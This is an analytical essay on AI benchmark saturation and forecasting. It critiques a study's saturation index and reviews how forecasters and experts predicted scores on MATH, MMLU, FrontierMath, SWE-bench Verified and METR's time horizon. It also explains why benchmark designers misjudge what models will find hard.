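Akhtar and colleagues calculate noise as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with ordinary standard errors the largest ones would almost never count as saturated. Another reason to assume extra noise is that prompts and settings can shift a score by several points, however many questions a test has. But the square root is an arbitrary way to allow for this, and it inflates the noise most on the largest tests. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 92% and 90% are nearly five ordinary standard errors apart, yet the index is still 0.78.

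When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary n, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of the paper's five. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. The paper doesn't report how many benchmarks would still count as saturated, but that number can't rise, because the ordinary n lowers the index of every benchmark whose top scores differ.

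The paper gives the full figures needed to recalculate the indices of five benchmarks. They include LiveBench, a general test with regular updates; LiveCodeBench, which tests programming; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods; and Humanity's Last Exam, a recent set of very hard questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Published index | Index with ordinary n |
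|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The ordinary n doesn't work well with these categories either. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, so the test is saturated, but its recalculated index is only 0.14. A better check is a standard significance test, which treats two scores as different if they are more than 1.96 ordinary standard errors apart. By this test, the leading models are tied on LiveBench and MATH-500 but distinguishable on the other three benchmarks.

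The same rule shows how far to trust the paper's two thresholds. If a benchmark has an index of 0.9 or more, its first and fifth models are also tied under the standard test if it has at most about 1,300 questions. With an index of 0.7, a tie is certain only up to about 116 questions.

### Twenty-nine of sixty

Akhtar and colleagues found an index of at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which is the basis for their headline finding that nearly half are saturated. Of those 29, 14 had an index of at least 0.9. That is a safer count of the benchmarks on which the leading models are really tied, though a few large tests among the 14 may still separate models.

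Neither count measures how many benchmarks are near their ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a tie close to the highest attainable score, but their index measures only the tie. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, although its best models score about 79%, and the paper calls it stagnant rather than solved. On the 400-question test, scores of 50% and 47% would give a higher index (0.96) than scores of 92% and 89%, because chance variation is greatest around 50%.

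A high saturation index can be misleading. In the study's data, the top five models on GPQA Diamond scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, which gives an index of at least 0.8 and would count as highly saturated. The best score has since risen to 96%, so the benchmark still had room to measure progress when its index was that high.

Age made surprisingly little difference. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% counted as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference amounts to two or three benchmarks and isn't statistically significant. The leading models' scores had bunched together on nearly as large a share of the young benchmarks as of the old ones, which gives some support to the idea that benchmarks run out early. But the study compared tests from different periods at a single point in time, so it doesn't show how any one of them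 aged.

The paper nevertheless concludes, from a regression, that age and the number of questions are the two strongest predictors of saturation. A regression estimates the effect of each property while holding the others constant. Both findings can be right if, for instance, older benchmarks tend to have more questions. Their size would then lower their indices and hide part of the effect of age until the regression separated the two.

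I would be wary of the regression for two reasons.

The index's formula includes the number of questions, so some link between the two is automatic. For example, with scores of 92% and 89%, going from 400 questions to 10,000 lowers the index from 0.90 to 0.59. The regression explains 88% of the variation between benchmarks, but it uses at least nine kinds of information about only 60 of them, so some of the close fit may be chance.

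The cause of the age effect is also uncertain, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't identify it. They suspect that developers gradually tune their models to familiar tests. But models have had more time to improve since an older test was released, and this alone would bring their scores together.

### Which precautions helped?

Many designers keep their questions secret so that models can't train on them. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. That advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. One version of the paper lists only four private benchmarks among the 60, and another lists eight. If secrecy halved the risk of saturation from 50% to 25%, a group of four would on average contain one saturated benchmark instead of two, and a study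 of this size could easily miss that difference.

The comparison of answer formats is more informative because the groups are larger and similar in age. The 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as the 28 with a fixed choice of answers. Generating questions from templates also made no clear difference, though only 14 benchmarks did this. Multilingual tests were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones, which may explain why they looked more durable.

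Fame made little difference to saturation within the sample. Benchmarks with more citations had higher saturation indices, but the link was no longer significant once Akhtar and colleagues accounted for the benchmarks' age. The number of developers' reports a benchmark appeared in was also almost unrelated to saturation. But most of the 60 benchmarks had to be popular to be included, so these results provide little evidence about obscure ones.

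The most encouraging result was that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older. Akhtar and colleagues state in their abstract that expert curation affects resilience, but in their results they say only that it may help and that age remains a confounding factor. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because only age and size had consistent effects in the regression.

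ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, the two benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues give as examples of durable expert-made benchmarks, have also lost most of their headroom. GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved the first two versions of ARC-AGI, and a model had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by mid-2024, well before the study's data end. One high score doesn't prove that the top five models are tied, but it leaves them little room to differ. BIG-Bench Hard may have looked unsaturated because the results were outdated. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards omit new models. In their conference slides, they use the first ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end, which fits its history better than calling it durable.

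The paper also suggests that benchmarks last longer if their makers keep adding questions that current models get wrong, as in Dynabench, or cover a very wide range of tasks, as in BIG-Bench. Neither is among the 60 benchmarks studied, so the paper doesn't test this. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are in the sample and get new questions, and both have high indices.

### Most benchmarks never get enough use to run out

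An older study, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022), covers far more of the field, with results for 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public database. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The study of how scores developed was limited to the 654 benchmarks (17%) with at least five entries in their record of best results, spread over at least a year.

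Those 654 benchmarks yielded 1,079 curves, because some used several measures of performance. A program sorted the curves by shape. In 460 the best result grew fairly steadily, in 378 it levelled off early, and in 241 it stayed nearly flat before a late jump. So early levelling-off was common, at 35% of curves, but not the usual pattern even among benchmarks that people kept using.

The shapes of these curves don't show how close the scores were to the ceiling. Ott and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so a benchmark on which scores rose from 40% to 45% could look like one on which they rose from 40% to 99%. A curve may also have flattened because researchers lost interest, or because the database missed later results. Ott and colleagues estimate that the database held only about a third of record-setting results. The data also predate today's language models, so the 35%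 is not an estimate for 2026.

The study does give good evidence that researchers use benchmarks unevenly. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In a comparison of 20 popular and 20 unpopular datasets, seven of the popular ones had their own leaderboard and none of the unpopular ones did. Popular benchmarks therefore attract more attempts to beat them, while most of the others fall out of use before anyone learns how long they would have lasted.

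The share of benchmarks that have run out also depends on which models an evaluator wants to compare. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) started with 56 benchmarks and dropped only four (7%) as saturated. To pass its check, a benchmark needed a normalised gap of at least 0.05 between the best model and the median one, rather than the fifth-best. A benchmark can easily pass that check while the leading models are tied, so the result doesn't contradict the 29 of 60. Evaluators still have plenty of benchmarks for telling a strong model from an average one, but far fewer for comparing the leaders.

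### Saturated does not mean set too easy

Even if half of popular benchmarks are saturated, fewer than half may have been too easy when they were made. A test that separates models for five years before it saturates was hard enough for most purposes, and the oldest benchmark in the study by Akhtar and colleagues was nine and a half years old.

A high index can also have causes that harder questions wouldn't fix. On a test with only 30 questions, scores of 95% and 85% give an index of 0.73, and the obvious remedy is to add questions. A test that is too hard can also count as saturated. If the best models score 5% and 2% on 400 questions, the index is 0.76.

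The study's closest measure of how many benchmarks were too easy is the 42.9% figure for those under two years old, but it also mixes these causes. Separating them would require each benchmark's launch score and the date its top models first tied near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper but did not list it among the predictors in their regression, so the study doesn't show whether a harder start makes a benchmark last longer.

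## Have people who forecast benchmark scores also guessed too low?

Forecasting contests supply the dates and numbers that most launch papers leave out. An organiser asks what the best score on a benchmark will be on a given day, and each forecaster gives a median and a range, or a full probability distribution. Results above almost the whole range, or a long run of results above the median, suggest that forecasters expect too little progress. A single result above the median is not enough to show this, because half of all results should fall there.

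Forecasters have mostly guessed too low. They badly underestimated language models in 2022, and expert panels seem to have done the same in 2025 and 2026. But several hundred people who forecast 2025 scores came fairly close on average, and some well-known believers in fast progress guessed too high.

### The first contest, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had made the MATH benchmark, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 (a test of video recognition) and adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a model recognises images altered to mislead it.

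In *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), Steinhardt compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the first year's results. Forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. They predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast, but resistance to altered images improved somewhat more slowly.

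The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. Google published Minerva's 50.3% on the day the question closed. The record the day before was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed then. Timing doesn't explain the MMLU error, because DeepMind's Chinchilla model had reached 67.5% three months earlier.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which is another possible explanation for the low forecasts. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result. He thought the MATH result of 50.3% would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the range. Minerva's score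 in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

The longer-range forecasts did no better. Hypermind's forecasters expected a little over 50% on MATH by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. The best score had already reached 94.8% by the end of 2024, according to the result of Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters there were predicting 95% when the question closed, but they could revise their forecasts until the last day, so their accuracy is little evidence of foresight.

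In July 2022, two weeks after Minerva came out, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. A year later, the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th, so he had guessed slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again guessed far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt had warned publicly that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, since combining two existing methods should give 74.2%.

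Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) ranks Metaculus and himself about equal first, then the AI experts in a separate tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on general, mostly geopolitical, questions), and Hypermind last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats such rankings as a guide to whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. Steinhardt's ranking is weak evidence for that, because it covers two benchmarks and the tournament had no questions about 2023, so he had to judge its participants' forecasts for 2024 against what Metaculus expected. The review also counts AI experts among those who underestimated progress in the first year, a claim Steinhardt based on his own reaction and conversations with colleagues.

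The contest's rules also held down the 2023 result. A better way of choosing among a model's answers added about ten points on MATH, but Steinhardt excluded it because its makers had trained on data that the rules didn't allow. That August, GPT-4 reached 84.3% using a tool for running code, which the contest's rule against calculators didn't allow. Such rules make it possible to score a forecast, but people who use a benchmark don't have to follow them. A designer who had relied on an accurate forecast of 69.6% would still have expected too much headroom.

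### The 2022 tournament

The separate tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear war and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

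| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The table is closer to one large error than to four, because faster-than-expected improvement in language models led to all four outcomes. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, but that calculation wrongly treats the outcomes as independent.

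Some of the superforecasters' early answers were hard to defend even at the time. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they answered. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time before taking Minerva into account. Several participants later cited his contest, and one took it as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

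The domain experts were clearly less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but that may not reflect better judgement. They predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, against the superforecasters' 0.32, and the true figure was 0.01. Green hydrogen also cost more than either group expected, and the experts had predicted the lower price. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

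Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

A designer can't conclude from these comparisons that a trend line is more reliable than a panel of experts on benchmarks. The comparisons cover all 38 questions, including those on bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy, and the four AI questions are too few to test this. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Benchmark scores change faster, and anyone who had assumed no change on MATH after Minerva would have been wrong by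 more than 40 points by the end of 2024.

### A survey that came close

The best evidence against a general habit of guessing too low comes from a survey by AI Digest, a publication that tracks AI progress. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the best scores of 2025. Epoch AI's analysis gives these medians and results:

| Benchmark | Score shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
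|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

RE-Bench, from the independent evaluation group METR, is scored on a scale where 0 is the score of the code a model starts with and 1 is the score of a strong reference solution, rather than in percentages. The second figures for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified are the scores OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open.

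Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasts that were too low look worse in percentage points than in log-odds. OSWorld's result was 12.6 points above the forecast and SWE-bench Verified's was 7.1 points below, but in log-odds the two errors are almost the same size, 0.57 and 0.55. If OSWorld scores rose steadily in log-odds, models passed the forecast score about three months before the end of the year.

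Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained it between 70% of the time (Cybench) and 87% of the time (SWE-bench Verified), which is close to the intended 80% and far better than Hypermind's record in 2022. But only about a third of respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones.

AI Digest recruited the forecasters mainly through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did no better than the rest, even though their views might have led them to forecast higher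 scores, which helps in a year of fast progress.

The 40% median forecast for FrontierMath in the table is less impressive than it looks, because it combines two opposite errors. About a third of respondents answered before o3's announcement, and their median was about 30 points too low. Those who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. Epoch AI's writer had expected more than 50% in May 2025 and later concluded that he had read too much into o3. OpenAI had also measured the 24% itself, whereas the final result came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was nearer 19%.

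Starting figures also distorted other answers. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the organisers gave respondents 35% as the best Cybench score because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. If respondents had started from 45% and expected the same gain in log-odds, their median forecast would have been about 71%, which would have roughly halved the error.

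The starting figure for forecasts on SWE-bench Verified was too high. AI Digest later decided not to count o3's 71.7%, because that score took the best of five attempts. The best score under the normal rule was then 62%. A respondent who forecast a rise from 71.7% to 88% would have forecast between 82% and 83% if they had started from 62% and expected the same gain in log-odds. That is close to the actual 80.9%. Not everyone used the higher figure, so this can't explain the whole overestimate, but it suggests that forecasters judged the pace of improvement better than their final numbers imply.

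The results are uncertain too. The RE-Bench score covers only five of its seven tasks and a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, so untested models may have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty. It began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence, because testing methods had changed and new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the same scale.

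### Forecasters who guessed too high

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, reported in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she came third in the survey despite guessing too high on every benchmark except FrontierMath. FrontierMath was the exception because she had submitted her answers about a week before o3 was announced.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that overestimated progress. It predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best score was 74.5%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the scenario's numerical measures advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace overall. That figure is weak evidence about benchmarks, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and others were about company revenues and valuations. The SWE-bench forecast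 also started from 72%, which appears to be the o3 score that AI Digest rejected.

The scenario's underlying forecasting model was about right on METR's time horizon, but its published curve, which contained a mistake, was much too fast. The time horizon, the nearest thing to a benchmark trend, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve.

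### The expert panel and the forecasts for 2026

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed 339 experts in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June 2026, according to The Decoder.

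The experts evidently underestimated AI, but their forecast is hard to score because they were asked about the flawed original test, while Fable 5's result comes from the corrected version. Even a perfect model might not have reached 75% on the original, so the median expert may have predicted an unattainable score.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best accuracy AI models would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

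That is probably true, but it is misleading to describe it as five years' progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, a score of 14% means about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model whose true success rate was 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best result by any model on any edition of the problems, so there are many chances for a lucky high score.

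For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. If it keeps doubling a little less than twice a year, as METR's 50% measure did from 2019 to 2025, a model will reach eight hours in early 2027.

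Cotra made her own forecasts for 2026 in January. The table sets them beside the panel's, with an asterisk for scores on the corrected FrontierMath:

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | LEAP experts | 14% in 2026 | 33% or more |
| Time horizon, 80% success | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours (May) |
| Time horizon, 50% success | Cotra | 24 hours by end of 2026 | about 12 hours (February) |
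| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Cotra | 80–85% by end of 2026 | 87%* (June) |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | LEAP experts | 75% by 2030 | 87%* (June) |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | Cotra | 169 by end of 2026 | 166 (September) |

A count made before the deadline is biased toward showing that forecasters guess too low, because a score can pass a forecast on any day, but we can't know that it fell short until the deadline. The forecasts that are still open therefore matter as much as the settled ones.

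Cotra abandoned her forecast of 24 hours within two months. The trend had implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she had added some because progress seemed to be speeding up. Then METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's test was running out of tasks long enough to score her forecast. It had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 12-hour estimate had a range from 5 to 66 hours.

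Cotra's forecast for the capabilities index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, has held up well. The record was 154 when she made it and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast of 169 continued the trend. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) puts Astra at 166 in September, close to that trend. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that two newer models led the index by November. General capability has therefore risen about as fast as Cotra expected, but forecasting a single benchmark requires more than getting the general pace right. The FrontierMath score that she associated with an index of 169 arrived early, from a model released before any had reached 166.

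### Who was wrong, and about what

In most of these exercises, AI experts expected more progress than superforecasters, who in turn expected more than the public. Results were usually higher than forecast, so the experts were also the most accurate and the public the least. But on the time horizon in 2026, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between computer scientists, economists, and people in industry or policy. About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, so a designer who consults two or three experts could easily get an unusual answer.

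Using AI models to forecast doesn't seem to avoid the problem. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had six models predict when particular scientific advances would appear. Every model's predictions were too late on average, by 5 to 36 months. Part of that lateness arises because the questions covered only advances that had appeared by March 2026. This left more room for late predictions than early ones, so even an unbiased forecaster would have seemed to predict too late. On whether an advance would happen at all, the models did about as well as chance.

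Forecast errors depended more on the subject than on the forecaster's profession. The worst underestimates were in mathematics, on MATH in 2022, the Olympiad, and FrontierMath, both before o3 and in the expert panel. Software engineering scores were sometimes above and sometimes below the forecasts, and robustness to altered images improved more slowly than expected. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked ten practical predictions in August and found that AI was well ahead of them in mathematics and roughly on schedule in video and event planning. No AI had come close to organising a wedding. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but added that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

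People who forecast benchmarks well can still misjudge AI's effects. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached about $30 billion. They also overestimated by more than a factor of three how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem.

The starting score may matter more to a benchmark designer than any of this. Three forecasts were made when the best models scored near the bottom of the scale: MATH at 7%, FrontierMath at 2% before o3, and the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems at 7%. In log-odds, these forecasts were too low by about 1.9, 1.7 and 1.1. On MMLU, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, where the best scores were already between about a quarter and two thirds, no error was larger than 0.6. Cybench, with an error of about 1.0, fits the pattern less well, though much of its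 error came from the outdated starting figure. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but low scores give forecasters little trend to extend, and most designers deliberately launch their benchmarks with scores near zero.

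## Why do designers misjudge what the next models will find hard?

Most benchmarks start with scores near zero, and that is where progress is hardest to see. Suppose the best models' log-odds on a new test rise by one unit every four months, from an initial score of 1%:

| Months after launch | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1.0% | |
| 4 | −3.60 | 2.7% | 1.7 |
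| 8 | −2.60 | 6.9% | 4.3 |
| 12 | −1.60 | 16.9% | 9.9 |
| 16 | −0.60 | 35.5% | 18.7 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 60.0% | 24.4 |
| 24 | 1.40 | 80.3% | 20.3 |

A straight line through the first eight months of scores rises about three points every four months, so someone extending it would expect 19% after two years. The actual score would be 80%, even though the models' pace of improvement never changed.

ARC-AGI-3 followed this pattern closely. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with the same standard software. The first gain was about 7 points and the second about 55, but in log-odds both were about 3.0. Two gains are too few to establish a trend, and ARC-AGI-3 scores measure efficiency as well as success, so the S-curve for right and wrong answers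 applies only loosely.

A score of exactly zero is worse, because it gives a designer no trend to extrapolate. On a test of 50 problems, a model that can solve 0.1% of such problems will almost always score zero, and one that can solve 5.8% will score zero about one time in twenty. Those two models are four units of log-odds apart, or 16 months of progress at the pace in the table.

A designer can avoid the straight-line mistake by working in log-odds, but that helps only if the log-odds rise steadily. On the first ARC-AGI, they rose by only about 0.7 in four years and then by about 2.6 within months. A forecast that assumed a smooth S-curve would have been wrong about both periods.

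### Judging by today's failures

Designers seldom write down how they arrived at their expectations, but forecasters sometimes do. In AI Digest's survey, a few dozen people explained their forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking tasks on which the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI's analysis of their explanations tentatively identifies two causes. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend and just expected the benchmark to be quite hard, though it was unclear how they turned that into a number. The other cause is unrelated to what models can do. Many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to report high scores, because strong hacking skills would bring scrutiny.

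Failing to extrapolate probably explains only part of the error, because the organisers had also given respondents an outdated starting score. Extrapolating doesn't reliably prevent errors either. The MATH paper extended a trend carefully but made the largest error of all, because it chose the wrong trend. Some forecasters of SWE-bench Verified guessed too high because they argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. The curve is steepest at 50%, and they were starting from 72%. One more unit of log-odds raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 72% only to 87%. On RE-Bench, a few respondents even predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the tasks' theoretical maximums.

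On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski described designing the MirrorCode benchmark. Each task gives a model the documentation for a command-line program and a compiled copy that it can run, but not the source code. The model has to write a program that behaves identically. The obvious way to make a task harder was to choose a larger program. By the time he recorded the episode, a model had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines. He guessed, very tentatively, that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do the same without AI.

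His explanation is that the tasks are unusually precise. A model can compare its output with the original's at any time, so it can measure its progress and keep working far beyond the amount of text it can process at once. The size of a program, which would exhaust a person, mattered less than he had expected. Even after seeing these results, he said that an AI rebuilding the largest software projects ever written still felt "intuitively shocking", and he didn't want to predict whether it would happen.

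### Hard for people, easy for machines

MirrorCode illustrates a more general problem. Designers often judge how hard a task will be for a model by how hard it is for people. The MATH team sorted problems into five difficulty levels, and the GPQA team asked experts to rate how hard its questions were. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that such labels mainly reflect what people find hard. Esposito and Zhang make the same assumption in their economic model, which ranks questions by how likely a competent expert is to answer correctly at the first attempt, then compares that ranking with AI models' capability on a single scale.

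Difficulty for humans and difficulty for models are only loosely related. *RIDE* (2025) compared the human difficulty levels of 2,000 mathematics problems with the average accuracy of 35 models at each level and found a correlation of −0.52. Models tended to do worse on the harder levels, but averaging over all the problems at a level removes much of the chance variation, so the correlation should have been stronger if human difficulty were a good guide to model difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates difficulty from models' own answers and reports little or no positive correlation with human measures on most datasets, and some negative correlations on MMLU-Pro.

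*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) helps explain why results vary so much. It covers 100 puzzles from several families, such as mazes and arithmetic. The researchers measured difficulty for people by how long they took, and for models by how much reasoning text they produced. Within a family, people and models mostly agreed on which puzzles were harder, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72, about as well as the models agreed with one another. When the researchers pooled all the families, the correlation turned negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic took people the most effort and every model the least, while mazes took models the most effort and people less than average.

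Human difficulty may therefore be a fair guide to which of two mazes is harder for a model, but a poor guide to whether mazes are harder than arithmetic. This is a problem for designers because their biggest decision is what kind of task to use. However, the evidence measures effort on puzzles that people and models solved, rather than failures, and the reversal comes largely from two task families.

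Human difficulty can also stop predicting model difficulty as models get stronger. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a fairly small model, solved 47% of the puzzles that people always got right and 18% of those they always got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people always got wrong, and the researchers couldn't find a single cause when they inspected those puzzles. A designer who had checked the human results against Aya's would have found them useful but learned little about what Sol couldn't do.

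Models can also fail at tasks that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) presents 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model tested, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which did well on FrontierMath, solved 3.5%.

If judging by human difficulty can lead designers to overestimate as well as underestimate how hard a task will be for models, it doesn't by itself explain why benchmarks so rarely last longer than expected. ARC Prize rejects human difficulty as a guide and looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. A model still reached 95% on the benchmark within 18 months.

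Designers who want a hard test misjudge its difficulty partly because they pick the questions that look hardest, and how hard a question looks is an imprecise guide to how hard models will find it. Suppose question difficulty for people and for models has a correlation of 0.5, and a designer picks questions that are two standard deviations harder than average for people. If the relationship is linear, those questions will on average be only one standard deviation harder than average for models. The test can therefore be easier for models than it looks, even if the guide is unbiased.

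### When the trial run undersells the model

Designers usually check difficulty by running current models on their questions. If the software around a model holds it back, its score partly reflects the software, and better software can later raise the score without a new model.

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly at the simple puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, so OpenAI's staff investigated. They found that the standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time with only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also cut off the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the software kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the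 model produced about a sixth as much text.

That is a gain of 1.4 in log-odds. Moving from Sol to Astra with the standard software gained 3.0, on a different set of games. If the two sets of games are comparable, the two settings produced nearly half the gain of a new model.

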